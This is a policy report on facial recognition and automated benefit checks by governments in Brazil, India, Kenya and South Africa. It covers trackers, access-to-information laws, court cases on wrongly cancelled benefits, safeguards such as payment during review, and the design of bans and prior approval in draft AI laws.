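A report on one system doesn't show how many others exist. In Brazil and India, campaigners and researchers keep the closest thing to a national register of these systems.

Projeto Panóptico has tracked facial recognition in Brazilian public security since 2019. According to its *Metodologia de Monitoramento*, staff search news sites, official gazettes, government transparency portals and social media, and send access-to-information requests. Members of the public can submit tips, which the team checks before adding them. Each project gets one of eight status labels, including "under study", "finished" and "in litigation". The monitor excludes projects in shops and banks.

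In September 2025 Nunes reported 442 projects and 87 million people potentially under watch, compared with 376 active projects and nearly 83 million people in April. If both project counts use the same definition, the number rose by about a sixth in five months, though some of the new entries may be older projects that the team had only just found. The population figure includes every resident of each municipality with such cameras in public places, even if there is only one camera, so it is better read as the number of people who live where the technology operates.

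India's Panoptic tracker, run by the Internet Freedom Foundation, relies on tender documents, news reports and requests under the Right to Information Act. Its total of 170 government systems includes some still at the tender stage, as does Panóptico's count of active projects, so neither figure measures how many systems are scanning faces today.

The trackers do work that a regulator with few staff would struggle to do, and the ANPD could use their free lists to decide which projects to inspect. The lists are least complete for the most secretive agencies, since they cannot include a system that no tender, newspaper or official reply mentions.

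### What a request can reveal

The Internet Freedom Foundation's requests revealed that Delhi Police uses an 80 per cent threshold for face matches and keeps weaker matches as leads. The threshold cannot be compared directly with São Paulo's 92 per cent because different software may score the same pair of faces differently. To judge the system, outsiders would need to know how many matches above 80 per cent were wrong.

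Another reply has had more practical effect, because Rahim's Supreme Court petition relies on the reply's admission that the police had never done an impact assessment.

The Indian law also puts pressure on individual officials, who can be fined 250 rupees a day, up to 25,000 rupees, for refusing a request without good reason or missing the deadline. They have to pay the fine personally. The information commissions that decide appeals have long queues and seldom impose it. Even so, the fine falls on the person who made the decision, unlike a fine on a ministry.

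### India narrows its access law

India's Right to Information Act of 2005 used to exempt personal information from release only if it had no relationship to any public activity or interest, or if releasing it would invade someone's privacy without justification. Even then, officials had to release it if the larger public interest required it. Section 44(3) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act replaced that clause with an exemption for any "information which relates to personal information". The change took effect in November 2025, 18 months before the duties meant to protect people's data from the state are due to take effect.

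The government points out in its defence that another clause of the 2005 Act still lets an official release exempt information when the public interest outweighs the harm. The amendment is therefore not an absolute ban. But officials once had to explain why a personal record deserved protection, and they can now refuse to release it because it is personal. The applicant must then show that the public interest outweighs the harm.

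Requests about police cameras should mostly still succeed, because thresholds, contracts and impact assessments are not personal information. Requests about eligibility checks are more likely to be refused. To show that software wrongly cancelled ration cards, a journalist has to compare official records with real households, and those records contain names. The names of officials who approved a system could also become harder to obtain.

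Petitioners have asked the Supreme Court to strike the amendment down, according to Fox Mandal's account of the litigation. In February 2026 the court sent their petitions to a larger bench and declined to suspend the amendment in the meantime.

### Access laws in Kenya and South Africa

Kenya's Access to Information Act (2016) and South Africa's Promotion of Access to Information Act (2000) both give effect to a right stated expressly in each country's constitution.

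| | India | Kenya | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Citizens | Citizens | Anyone |
| Normal deadline | 30 days | 21 days | 30 days |
| Who reviews a refusal | Information commissions | Commission on Administrative Justice, the national ombudsman | Information Regulator or a court |
| Personal information | Exempt, unless the public interest outweighs the harm | Exempt if release would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy | Exempt if release would be unreasonable; does not cover an official's position or functions |

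The last row shows that a country can protect privacy with a narrower exemption than India's. A South African official could not cite privacy to hide who approved a camera contract. South Africans can also request records from a private company if they need them to protect a right, and that could include the supplier of a police system.

One advantage of Kenya's arrangement is that its ombudsman handles refused information requests, so these requests do not compete with privacy complaints for the ODPC's investigators. In South Africa, one regulator handles both.

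In all three countries, the law treats an agency's failure to answer by the deadline as a refusal, which the applicant can appeal at once. Paraná's education secretariat gained months by ignoring the ANPD's questions. Under these access laws, silence still delays the applicant but cannot prevent a review. But the police can refuse for substantive reasons, because each law protects information whose release would endanger security or an investigation.

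### When publication changes nothing

Smart Sampa's second report showed more false matches than the first, and no rule required the city to respond. The city has addressed some problems, as with the threshold, but it chose which ones and when.

The reports also missed a serious failure. On 20 October 2026 the news site UOL revealed that 181 usernames and passwords for the system had been exposed online, along with registration data on more than 6,000 security agents and instructions for copying the platform's interface (Crobelatti, 2026, *Conselho Nacional de Direitos Humanos pede suspensão do Smart Sampa*). The exposure had lasted about 11 months. The programme's council is supposed to tell the municipal comptroller about breaches of confidentiality, but the public learned of this one from journalists.

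Crítica's *Nunes diz que vazamento no Smart Sampa foi por falha humana* (2026) reported that the mayor blamed the Smart Sampa leak on human error, removed an employee and ordered facial recognition for anyone logging in to the system. By 28 October the National Human Rights Council had asked for the whole programme to be suspended, but its requests do not bind the city. The police, who can compel evidence, had opened an inquiry by 13 November, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Polícia de SP abre inquérito para investigar falhas no Smart Sampa* (2026).

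## Safeguards for people who lose benefits or identity

A family whose ration card stops working needs help at the shop or the welfare office before anyone has had time to study published figures. The ministries whose automated checks decide who gets food, grants and health cover have fewer exemptions from data laws than the police, but regulators take years over a case. The family's protection therefore depends largely on what ministry staff are required to do before and after they act on the software's result.

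### Four safeguards

**Notice with reasons** means the ministry tells a person what it is about to do and which record it relied on. With such a notice, the widow in Telangana could have replied that the car belonged to a different man.

One safeguard is for an official to review the record and the person's answer, and sign the decision, before the benefit stops. This helps little if overruling the software takes more work than accepting it, as in Telangana. People also make mistakes. Staff at Brazil's social security agency wrongly refused claims about as often as its software did.

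**Payment during review.** The benefit continues until the ministry has finished checking.

**An appeal that needs no lawyer or smartphone.** The claimant can appeal in person or through a relative, and can bring new evidence.

| Safeguard | Who bears a mistake by the software | Who bears the delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | The family, often without knowing the reason | The family |
| Notice with reasons | The family, unless it can answer in time | The family, if the benefit has already stopped |
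| Human decision first | The ministry, which pays staff to find it | The ministry, which pays the benefit until the official decides |
| Payment during review | The ministry, which has paid for a needless review | The ministry |
| Appeal after the benefit stops | The family, until it wins | The family |

### Telangana's cancelled ration cards

S.Q. Masood, the activist who also challenged Telangana's police over facial recognition, brought the Supreme Court case over the state's cancelled ration cards. The state's High Court had dismissed his petition because the pandemic lockdown was over. In April 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) called that ruling "cryptic" and ordered the state to field-check all of the roughly 1.9 million cancelled cards, whose holders had never had a hearing. The judges also told officials to deal quickly with card holders' complaints, according to Deccan Herald's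 *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*.

The order put the work on the state, since no family had to prove anything before an official came to check. But some of those visits would come six years after the cancellation. Parasa, who investigated a viral claim about the cancellations, cites a December 2023 newspaper report that officials found about 983 cards eligible and restored them. If that count covers the whole state, officials restored about one card in 1,900. But it may cover only Medchal district, where the viral post put the cancellations at 95,040, according to Digiteye India's *Did Telangana govt cancel 95,040 ration cards in Medchal district?*, and the rate would then be about one in 97.

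Either rate could mean that most of the cancellations were correct, as the state has argued. But the state was checking its own decisions, and families who were poor in 2016 may have moved or earned more by 2022. An independent check of a random sample would have been cheaper and more informative. With a sample of 2,000 cards, checkers could have measured an error rate of 5 per cent to within about one percentage point.

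Winning in court did not bring food quickly either. At least five women challenged their cancellations in the High Court, which found two of them eligible in November 2023. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich* reports that the two still had to wait for the state to issue new cards. The state invited applications in January 2024 and used the same software to check them, South First reported. The South First's *CM Revanth Reddy to launch statewide ration card distribution on 14 July* (2025) says the state planned to start distributing the cards on 14 July 2025, 20 months after the ruling. At the 2025 ration of 6 kilograms of rice per person a month, a family of four would miss 480 kilograms in that time.

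### When the record says a person does not exist

The Reporters' Collective also found a living man whose pension stopped because the state had recorded him as dead. Mistakes about identity are harder to correct than mistakes about income, because the claimant may need the disputed identity to complain.

Indian states now ask ration-card holders to confirm their identity electronically, usually with a fingerprint linked to Aadhaar. In Punjab, 2.07 million of 15.17 million beneficiaries, about one in seven, had not done so, according to government figures (Parliament of India, 2025). These people could include invented beneficiaries and those who have died, but also labourers with worn fingerprints and people who never heard of the requirement. The Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution told Parliament that it had advised states to verify doubtful cards, including in the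 field. But it had no data on how many cards states had cancelled because of the identity check, so it could not know whether they followed its advice.

South Africa's Department of Home Affairs used to block identity numbers that it suspected were duplicates or fraudulent, which could cut a person off from a bank account or a grant. In January 2024 the High Court in Pretoria held that the department had to follow a fair procedure, including hearing the person, before blocking a number. The department could still look for fraud.

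### South Africa's distress grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand a month to adults aged 18 to 59 who have almost no income. People apply online. The social security agency, SASSA, compares their details with tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and Home Affairs records, then asks the banks how much money came into their accounts. It refuses anyone who received more than 624 rand that month.

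The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged these rules in the High Court. Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, ruled for them on nearly every point. All the parties accepted that the government databases were unreliable because nobody updated them regularly. The state argued that applicants should correct their own entries, which the judge called absurd because the databases belong to the government. The bank check counted every deposit as income, including one-off gifts and money the applicant was holding for someone else. SASSA had called the check a "blunt instrument" in its own reports.

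The judge also found that the appeal process could not correct these errors. Applicants could appeal only online and could not submit anything missing from the original application, so someone listed as employed in an old payroll record could not send in a dismissal letter. The state conceded that this was too narrow. Twala removed the word "not" from the regulation so that appellants could send new evidence, and added words letting people apply at SASSA's offices. He declared the database and bank checks invalid.

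POPIA restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing, but the Twala case was based on the constitutional rights to equality and social security. The Information Regulator was not a party, and the claimants did not need it to act first. They did need a law clinic and affidavits from people whom the system had refused.

The number of people the system wrongly refuses is less certain than the judgment's tone suggests. The judgment cites a 2021 report, by a university research unit and a Treasury team, that estimated a false rejection rate of 35 per cent. At that rate, the system would wrongly refuse about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, and at 370 rand a month they would lose about 20 billion rand a year. The researchers inferred the rate from the age of the unemployment data and the speed at which people change jobs, not from a sample of refused applicants, and they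 did so before the bank check became decisive in 2022.

*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, at the appeal hearing in August 2026, the claimants put the database error rate at 33 per cent and said that 99 per cent of appeals failed. The failure rate alone proves little, since people who do not qualify also appeal. But the 2021 report suggested that almost all refusals at the time were wrong, and appeals could hardly fail so often under those conditions unless the tribunal was relying on the same faulty data.

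### The state's case on appeal

Cost was one of the two main reasons the state's lawyers gave the Supreme Court of Appeal for keeping the automated checks. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Treasury put the cost of the changes at between 93 and 139 billion rand a year. But that range depends on how far the state would raise the grant and the income limit, which Twala had also ordered it to plan for, so it is not the cost of fair checks alone. In the High Court, the state had estimated that excluding gifts and one-off deposits from income would add up to 60 billion rand.

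The second reason was staff. There are about 15 million people on the system, and SASSA's lawyer said that replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". By a rough calculation, that depends on how often officials review refusals. SASSA pays about 8.5 million people and does not pay the other 6.5 million. Spending ten minutes on each refusal every month would take about 7,700 officials working 140 hours a month. Reviewing each refusal once a year at the same pace would take about 650. The minister responsible for SASSA has announced more than 1,000 contract workers for its offices, so yearly reviews are feasible.

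The monthly check therefore creates most of the load, and it also affects the claimant's legal position. The state describes the grant as relief awarded month by month, so each month brings a new decision and there is no existing payment to continue during a review. A ministry could avoid a payment-during-review rule by dividing a benefit into one-month awards. Twala held that the grant has the same legal status as the country's other social grants, which makes the month-by-month argument harder to sustain.

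Twala's remedy was broader than it had to be. The claimants had offered an alternative in which SASSA would report to the court on how it was fixing the bank check and would disregard the check's results until the court was satisfied. An appeal court that thinks Twala went too far could still order this. The state could then use its data to find doubtful cases but not to refuse anyone a grant.

The state's appeal suspended the 2025 ruling, so the checks continue (Daily Maverick, 2026). The appeal court had still not ruled as of 25 November 2026 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). By then, a person the system had wrongly refused every month since the High Court judgment had lost about 8,000 rand.

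### Kenya's health contributions

Kenya's Social Health Authority uses software to set insurance charges rather than to refuse benefits. Since October 2024, workers outside formal employment have had to pay 2.75 per cent of their income for public health insurance. Most have no payslip, so the authority estimates what they earn. It uses a proxy means test, which predicts a household's living standard from things an official can see or ask about. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, working with Africa Uncensored and The Guardian, found that the formula has 43 inputs, including the roof, the toilet, the source of drinking water and the sex of the head of household.

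The formula is a linear regression. Each answer has a weight, and the weighted sum predicts the logarithm of the household's spending per person. Statisticians set the weights from a 2021 survey of 17,000 households, with separate versions for towns and rural areas. The authority at first ignored a request for the formula and disclosed it only after the ombudsman ordered a reply. It kept the weights secret. The journalists calculated their own weights from the same survey, so their version may differ from the real one.

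In one test, the formula rated 80 per cent of the poorest households as better off than they were and got 16 per cent right. It rated more than 60 per cent of the richest as poorer than they were. Of the households in the poorest 40 per cent, it placed 39 per cent above that group.

This pattern follows from the mathematics. On average, the formula places a household at only a fraction of its true distance from the mean. That fraction equals R², the share of the differences between households that the formula explains. In rural areas R² was 0.46, so the formula will typically place a family that is one standard deviation below the mean only 0.46 standard deviations below it. If one standard deviation is 0.6 on the logarithmic scale (an invented but plausible figure), the family lives on 55 per cent of the typical amount but the formula estimates 76 per cent, which makes its contribution about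 38 per cent too high. Newer survey data could correct outdated weights but would not remove this effect.

One elderly couple in the survey sometimes skipped meals. The formula rated them as better off because they had a covered toilet, a radio and a year of vocational training, and would have charged them more than two and a half times the right amount. A household that receives such a bill cannot find out which answer raised it unless it knows the formula's weights.

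Before the launch, the consultancy IDinsight warned the authority that the system was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households", and proposed changes. Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, reporting for Africa Uncensored, write that the government went ahead despite the warnings. When the journalists tested IDinsight's proposed changes, the share of low-income households in the correct band fell from 54 to 47 per cent.

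In May 2026 the authority replied that the tool is equitable and protects low-income households (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). It said that countries such as Colombia and Indonesia use the same method (Radio Generation, *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*). They do, but wide use does not excuse errors common to the method. The authority's best point is that the old insurer charged informal workers a flat amount whatever their income, so even a poor estimate may be fairer. It also said that 54 per cent of formally employed contributors now pay less (Nairobi Leo), but it bases their contributions on known salaries, so the figure is not evidence about the formula.

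Payment during review needs a different form here because the household is the one paying. The equivalent safeguard would let a household that disputes its estimate pay the minimum contribution of 300 shillings a month and keep its cover until an official reviews the case. The authority would have to wait for the difference, which it could collect if its estimate proved right.

### School registers and Bolsa Família

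Brazil's Bolsa Família programme requires pupils aged six to 18 in recipient households to attend school at least 75 per cent of the time, and those aged four and five at least 60 per cent. Schools record attendance, and the programme normally responds to a first recorded failure with a warning. After repeated failures, it can block, suspend and finally cancel the payment. These steps give a family time to object before it loses the money for good.

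An automated register can undermine this protection because its errors repeat. If a girl attends 90 per cent of the time and the software recognises her on 98.5 per cent of those days, her recorded attendance is about 89 per cent. The study of eight-year-old photographs that the ANPD cited in its order against Paraná's schools found a recognition rate of only 71.3 per cent. At that rate, her record would show 64 per cent, and her family would fail the condition month after month although her attendance had not changed. The software would have to recognise her at least 83 per cent of the time for her to meet the minimum. Teachers could prevent this by correcting the register, if the rules allow them to.

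Bill 1.225/2026 would void attendance records made with facial recognition if the system has no way to review them. A school could not use those records against a family, even if no regulator had inspected the system. But a review mechanism could exist on paper without any parent knowing about it, and if a void record counted as an absence, the child would be worse off than before. A safer rule would treat a pupil as present on any day for which the school has no valid record.

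### What continued payment costs

The main objection to paying people during a review is that some of them do not qualify, and that fraudsters will take advantage. Let q be the share of people under review who turn out not to qualify, g the monthly grant and m the number of months that the review takes. For each person under review, the expected losses are:

If payment continues, the state loses q × g × m.

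If payment stops, entitled people lose (1 − q) × g × m.

The size of the grant and the length of time cancel out when comparing the cost of continuing payments with the cost of stopping them, so continuing costs less overall whenever q, the probability that the recipient is ineligible, is below 50 per cent. This counts a rand lost by the treasury the same as a rand lost by a poor family. If the family's rand counts three times as much, continuing is better until q reaches 75 per cent.

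For South Africa's other grants, such as pensions and child support, SASSA had completed 201,000 reviews of flagged grants partway through the 2025/26 financial year. It cancelled 35,000 and reduced 8,600, according to Now In SA. So q was about 17 per cent, and 78 per cent of the people under review kept their full grant. The cancellations saved 28.5 million rand a month, or about 814 rand each. If the grants kept in full were of similar size, stopping payments to everyone under review for a month would have saved that amount by withholding about 128 million rand from people who were entitled to it. The state might pay them later, but they would still have needed money for food that month.

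These figures leave out people who never completed a review. Social development minister Dina Pule said in *Media briefing on plans to strengthen social development sector* that SASSA flagged more than 420,000 people in 2025/26, of whom over 240,000 completed the review and about 160,000 did not. Even if all 160,000 were ineligible, q would be only about one half. Some surely had not seen the message or could not reach an office.

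Pule also expected 350,000 reviews in 2026/27 to save 1.5 billion rand. At the earlier cancellation rate, they would end about 61,000 grants and save about 600 million a year. If people who do not respond also lost their grants, at the 2025/26 rate, the saving would be about 1.7 billion, which is much closer to the ministry's projection. The ministry may expect reviews to find more ineligible people than before, but an agency that counts unanswered messages as savings has little reason to make sure people receive them.

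The Treasury has added to this pressure by making part of SASSA's budget conditional on monthly income checks against bank records and government databases, according to GroundUp's *SASSA expects to save R341-million by tightening screenings*. The checks respond to a real problem, since two Stellenbosch University students uncovered possible large-scale fraud in the distress grant in 2024. SASSA also argues, in SAnews' *SASSA steps up grant controls* (2026), that it cannot rely on old information because people's circumstances change.

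A state can check claims as often as it likes without stopping payments. If it doubts a claimant's income, it could keep paying until a fixed deadline and recover any overpayments afterwards, so that a cheat would gain little by stalling. Payments to an invented claimant would go to a thief, so the state could withhold money when it has evidence that an identity is false, if it offers an in-person check within days.

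### A rule that the payment system can carry out

SASSA already uses a version of payment during review for those other grants. It pays the people it selects for review on a fourth payment day, after everyone else, and they should then visit an office, according to SASSA's *Grants under review to be paid on the fourth payment day* (2026). The late payment also serves as a notice to people whose phone numbers have changed. Claimants who do not respond can still lose the grant.

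A rule that benefits continue until a review is finished can work even with a weak regulator, because enforcing it takes no inspectors or engineers and nobody has to prove that the software is wrong. Claimants know on payday whether the money has come, and a judge who hears a complaint need only check whether the review was over when the payment stopped. The ministry also has a reason to finish quickly, since it pays for every month of delay.

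SASSA set out its arrangement for continuing payments in a press statement, and another statement could end it. A statute would protect the rule from the ministry that has to pay for it. The rule also does not help new applicants, who have no payment to continue. For them, the best equivalent is a short deadline after which the ministry must pay provisionally if it has not decided their claim.

Even a good rule fails if people at the counter do not know it. In January 2025 SASSA suspended distress grants that it suspected were fraudulent and told people to check their status online, although it had switched off its online verification service. GroundUp's *Why was my SASSA grant stopped in December and January?* reports that the Legal Resources Centre, a public-interest law group, objected that recipients had received no notice. In August 2026, the month of the fourth-day payments, a Daily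 Maverick report carried by allAfrica (2026) still described lawful recipients of various grants losing money without warning and queuing before dawn.

Black Sash, a South African human rights organisation, accepts that the state may review grants but wants SASSA to pause the reviews until it has trained its local staff and told communities how the process works. Training takes time and clerks leave, but the ministry can depend less on them if the payment software cannot remove a name from the payment list until an official has entered a decision, a reason and the date of the notice. Claimants need to see this rule in plain words on text messages, payment slips and ration shop walls, with the address of an office where they can appeal in person.

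## Bans, prior approval and the new AI laws

A rule that benefits continue until a review ends is easy to apply. A duty to treat claimants fairly would cover more kinds of wrong, but someone would have to decide what is fair in each case. Legislators writing AI rules face the same choice. They can ban a use, require permission before a system starts, or give agencies a general duty to manage its risks. India, Brazil, Kenya and South Africa have each drafted an AI bill, policy or set of guidelines since 2023, but none has yet become a statute.

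### What a precise rule costs

The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed this choice in a 1992 article on rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes what the law permits before anyone acts. A standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, leaves the details to whoever judges the case afterwards. Writing a rule takes lawmakers more work, since they must study the problem and agree on a figure, but it saves drivers, police and judges from having to work out the answer each time, as they must under a standard.

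Suppose that writing a rule takes R working days and applying it to one case takes r, and that a standard takes S and s. Over N cases, the rule takes less work in total if

R + rN < S + sN, which means N > (R − S) / (s − r).

In an invented example, a precise rule on police cameras takes 5,000 days of work to write and five days per case to apply, while a general duty takes 1,000 days to write and 40 days per case to apply. The rule takes less work in total once there are about 115 cases. If each of Brazil's 376 active facial-recognition projects were one case, the rule would take about 6,900 days and the general duty about 16,000.

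To deal with every project within a year, the regulator would need 68 inspectors under the general duty and nine under the rule. Writing the rule takes more work, but that work falls on legislators and ministry lawyers, and a country with a weak regulator may still have plenty of those.

Kaplow argued that standards are better than rules for rare and varied cases, where writing a rule would take more work than it saved. A rule can also be so complicated that nobody follows it. A standard gradually turns into a rule as decisions accumulate, which is why Brazil's ANPD could reuse its analysis of football clubs against Paraná's schools.

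### Bans, permits and general duties

| Design | What the enforcer has to establish | If the enforcer does nothing | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | Whether the agency used the system | The use stays illegal | Secret use, or use through a private company |
| Permission before launch | Whether the agency has a permit and, earlier, whether it deserves one | The system stays off, unless the law treats silence as consent | An overloaded office approves everything |
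| General duty to manage risk | Whether the agency managed the risk well enough | The system runs | The office completes few cases |
| Expiry date | Whether the date has passed | The permission ends | Routine renewal |

India's Data Protection Board has no members, so nobody can enforce a general duty to manage risk. If the law instead required the Board's permission for new police camera systems, no force could lawfully launch one until the government appointed members, which would give the government a reason to do so quickly. The government might also respond by amending the law, but it would have to do that in Parliament.

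A ban can be enforced without a regulator or evidence of how often the software errs. An audit court can refuse to let a city buy a forbidden product, and a defence lawyer can ask a judge to throw out an arrest that relied on one.

### Approval by an overloaded office

Critics of prior approval expect an understaffed office to sign whatever it receives. In India, for example, a central committee meets every two months to review the government's orders to intercept communications. The Srikrishna committee, which drafted the country's first data-protection bill, reported in 2018 that the central government was issuing about 7,500 to 9,000 such orders a month, so each meeting had 15,000 to 18,000 to review. An eight-hour meeting would leave less than two seconds for each order.

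South Africa's POPIA has a prior-approval rule that makes this problem worse. For some kinds of processing, including reusing identity numbers to link one organisation's records with another's, the organisation must wait for the Information Regulator's decision. The Regulator has four weeks to give a first answer and at most 13 more if it investigates. If it misses those limits, the organisation may presume that the decision is in its favour, so a shortage of staff leads to automatic approvals.

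Parliament could reverse the presumption, so that silence meant no, but useful systems would then wait as long as harmful ones.

Limiting approval to a few uses would help more. Researchers' counts suggest that Brazil adds at most about 160 facial-recognition projects a year. Checking their documents at ten days per project would take about seven people, and full technical inspections at 40 days each would take 29. The ANPD's new career staff could handle the document checks even while the agency supervises children's platforms.

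Even a careless approval process is of some use if the agency must publish its application first. Courts in Brazil and Kenya acted fastest when claimants could point to a missing document and an approaching date, and a permit procedure gives outsiders both.

### Permissions that expire

Approval before launch misses later changes, and police systems change a lot. Smart Sampa's watch-list, for example, more than doubled within a year. If São Paulo's permission had lasted for a fixed period and capped the number of faces and cameras, the city would have had to justify the growth. Renewals would add casework, though. Three-year permits for Brazil's 442 projects would bring about 147 renewals a year, roughly doubling the work of approving new ones. A legislature should stagger the expiry dates, or the renewals will arrive together.

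Governments often renew temporary powers out of habit. India's anti-terrorism law of the 1980s, known as TADA, lasted two years at a time. Parliament renewed it several times, then let it lapse in 1995 after widespread complaints of abuse. Its critics needed only a government unwilling to defend another renewal, rather than a majority to repeal it. The central government must also review every six months whether parts of the north-east are still "disturbed", a status that gives soldiers special powers. It has extended that status in much of Nagaland for decades. One difference is that Parliament had to vote on TADA in public, whereas the executive renews its own powers in Nagaland by notification.

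If a moratorium, or temporary ban, ends on a fixed date, a police force only has to wait for it to expire. The ban Rahim seeks in his petition to India's Supreme Court would avoid this problem, because it would last until Parliament acted.

### Four drafts

| | What the text asks of the state | Who would enforce it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: Bill 2338/2023 | No live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for police | The ANPD as coordinator | Passed the Senate in 2024; Chamber vote postponed until after the October 2026 elections |
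| Kenya: Artificial Intelligence Bill | Duties on high-risk systems, including in public administration | A new AI Commissioner | Senate committee advised dropping it, December 2026 |
| South Africa: draft national policy | Rights assessments for every public-sector system | At least five new bodies | Withdrawn; new draft due by March 2027 |
| India: governance guidelines | Nothing binding | Existing regulators | Published November 2025 |

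### Brazil's ban and its exceptions

Bill 2338 comes closest to a ban. In his 2025 presentation to the Chamber of Deputies, Nunes quoted article 13 as forbidding real-time remote biometric identification in places open to the public, with two exceptions. Police could use it when "strictly necessary" to prevent a concrete threat or to find a specific victim of crime or suspect in a serious crime. Authorities could also use it to look for missing people, under regulations the government would write later.

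Nunes objected that the bill does not define "strictly necessary" or "serious crime" and requires no specific law for the excepted uses. In Kaplow's terms, the exceptions turn a rule back into a standard that the police are the first to apply. The European Union's AI Act also lets police search for victims and suspects with live facial recognition, but it lists the crimes that qualify and requires a judge or independent authority to approve each use. In emergencies, police can start first but must request approval within a day. A Brazilian judge could check compliance with a similar list of crimes in minutes.

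The effect on Smart Sampa would depend heavily on the wording. A parent who owes child support is not a suspect in a serious crime, so many of the network's arrests would fall outside the exceptions Nunes quoted. But the cameras have to scan every face to find one missing person, so the city could argue for keeping them all on. Adding an exception for anyone with an outstanding warrant would legalize nearly everything the network now does.

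The bill has moved slowly. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* reported that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had ruled out a vote that week because the rapporteur was still writing his report. According to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026), Motta also wanted an agreement with the Senate first. The agreement matters because a bill that the Chamber amends goes back to the Senate. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by July Congress had postponed the vote until after the elections. Police forces can keep installing cameras without the law.

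### The human rights council's resolution

Brazil's National Human Rights Council (CNDH) unanimously approved a text on facial recognition in October 2025. The preamble to CNDH's *Resolução Nº 17, de 10 de novembro de 2025* (2025) cites a UN rapporteur's call for a moratorium and a European Parliament committee's call for a ban, but the articles do not ban the technology. They recommend that before using live facial recognition, police show scientifically that it works, assess bias and other impacts, log each operation and accept independent supervision. The resolution suggests that an outside body run or validate the tests, so that police do not rely on the supplier's word.

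The firmer provisions would require public bodies to notify the ANPD before launching a new system and to publish a version of their impact assessments within 90 days. If an agency ignores these requirements, the CNDH can inform prosecutors, auditors or the ANPD, or ask the agency to explain. The CNDH cannot fine anyone or stop a system, and the ANPD has little power over police data.

Public bodies do not seem to have changed much in response to the resolution. Paraná's large camera tender came after it and still lacked safeguards that the resolution recommends, and within a year the council was asking for Smart Sampa to be suspended. The resolution may still be useful as a checklist for judges and auditors who can give orders.

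### The case against a ban

A ban gives up benefits, since Smart Sampa catches fugitives and finds missing people, even if its effect on crime is still in doubt. Software also improves, so a ban based on today's error rates may stay in force after those rates have fallen. But legislators can repeal a ban when the evidence changes, and a police force that wants repeal would have a reason to produce that evidence.

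The benefits also depend on which use the law forbids. A ban on live searches of crowds would still let a pension office compare one face with one record and let detectives run a crime-scene photograph through a database. The council's resolution makes this distinction by covering only immediate use.

Missing children are the most sympathetic case for an exception. In 2018 Delhi Police reported 2,930 matches within four days after comparing photographs of about 45,000 children in care homes with records of missing children. That search used stored photographs, so a ban on live recognition would have allowed it. Its value is also doubtful, since the ministry for women and children told the Delhi High Court the next year that the system's accuracy was below 1 per cent and that it could not tell boys from girls.

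Exceptions for finding missing people also tend to grow, as they did in Delhi and São Paulo. Once a city has paid for the cameras, adding a new list of faces costs little.

Another objection is that banning police use of facial recognition shifts it to private cameras. This happened in New Orleans, where a 2022 ordinance limited police to searching for specific suspects in violent crimes. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that a private non-profit group had been sending live facial-recognition alerts from its own cameras to officers' phones, and that the alerts had led to dozens of arrests. The proposal to link shopping centres' cameras to Paraná's police network could let police there use private cameras in a similar way.

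Careful drafting can close most of this gap. The council's safeguards apply whenever a public body buys, receives, requests or gains access to live facial recognition or information derived from it, or has a company use it on the body's behalf. A ban with the same wording would have covered the alerts in New Orleans, but someone would still have had to discover them, as journalists did.

### Do police obey bans?

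In 2022 more than 50 Brazilian legislators took part in a campaign to file city and state bills against facial recognition in public places, but no state or large city appears to have passed a ban. Sergipe's state government suspended police use on its own and can reverse that decision at any time.

The Kenyan High Court's 2019 interim order on the Huduma Namba identity programme is the closest example of a tested ban in the four countries. The government complied more fully with the ban on collecting DNA than with the requirement that enrolment be voluntary. A clerk can follow the ban by skipping a step, but deciding whether someone enrolled freely requires judgment.

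Some American cities have had bans for longer. San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition in 2019 and Austin in 2020. The Washington Post found in 2024 that officers had asked other police forces to run searches for them, at least five times in San Francisco and 13 in Austin. These officers evaded the bans, but a handful of searches over several years is far less surveillance than a network that scans a whole city. Both cities have local newspapers, active councils and public-records laws that work reasonably well, so evasion could be more common where these are weaker.

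### Kenya's bill

Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill had its first reading on 2 April 2026 (Parliament of Kenya, *Bill Digest*, 2026). Like the EU's AI Act, it sorts systems into four levels of risk. It would prohibit those that pose an unacceptable threat to safety or fundamental rights (Chambers, *Corporate Governance 2026*, 2026). Capital FM's *From AI Ethics Slogans to Auditable Systems* (2026) lists public administration among the high-risk sectors that would carry most of the new duties.

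The bill would need a lot of staff. It proposes an AI Commissioner to register systems, audit them and investigate complaints, an AI Authority to set standards and supervise trials, and an advisory committee (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). The ODPC already worries about losing its experts to industry, and the three new bodies would recruit from the same small pool of experts.

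The Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October for another reason. It thought that fines of up to 5 million shillings or a share of turnover, along with possible prison terms and continuing compliance duties, would drive out small developers. Ngugi finds this fear reasonable, because Kenya's AI companies are mostly start-ups with thin margins. But the objection hardly applies to the police or the Social Health Authority, which have no turnover to fine and cannot leave the market. A short bill covering only police biometrics and decisions on public benefits would have met most of the committee's concern. Some start-ups that sell to the state would still have borne part of the cost, but far fewer than under the present text.

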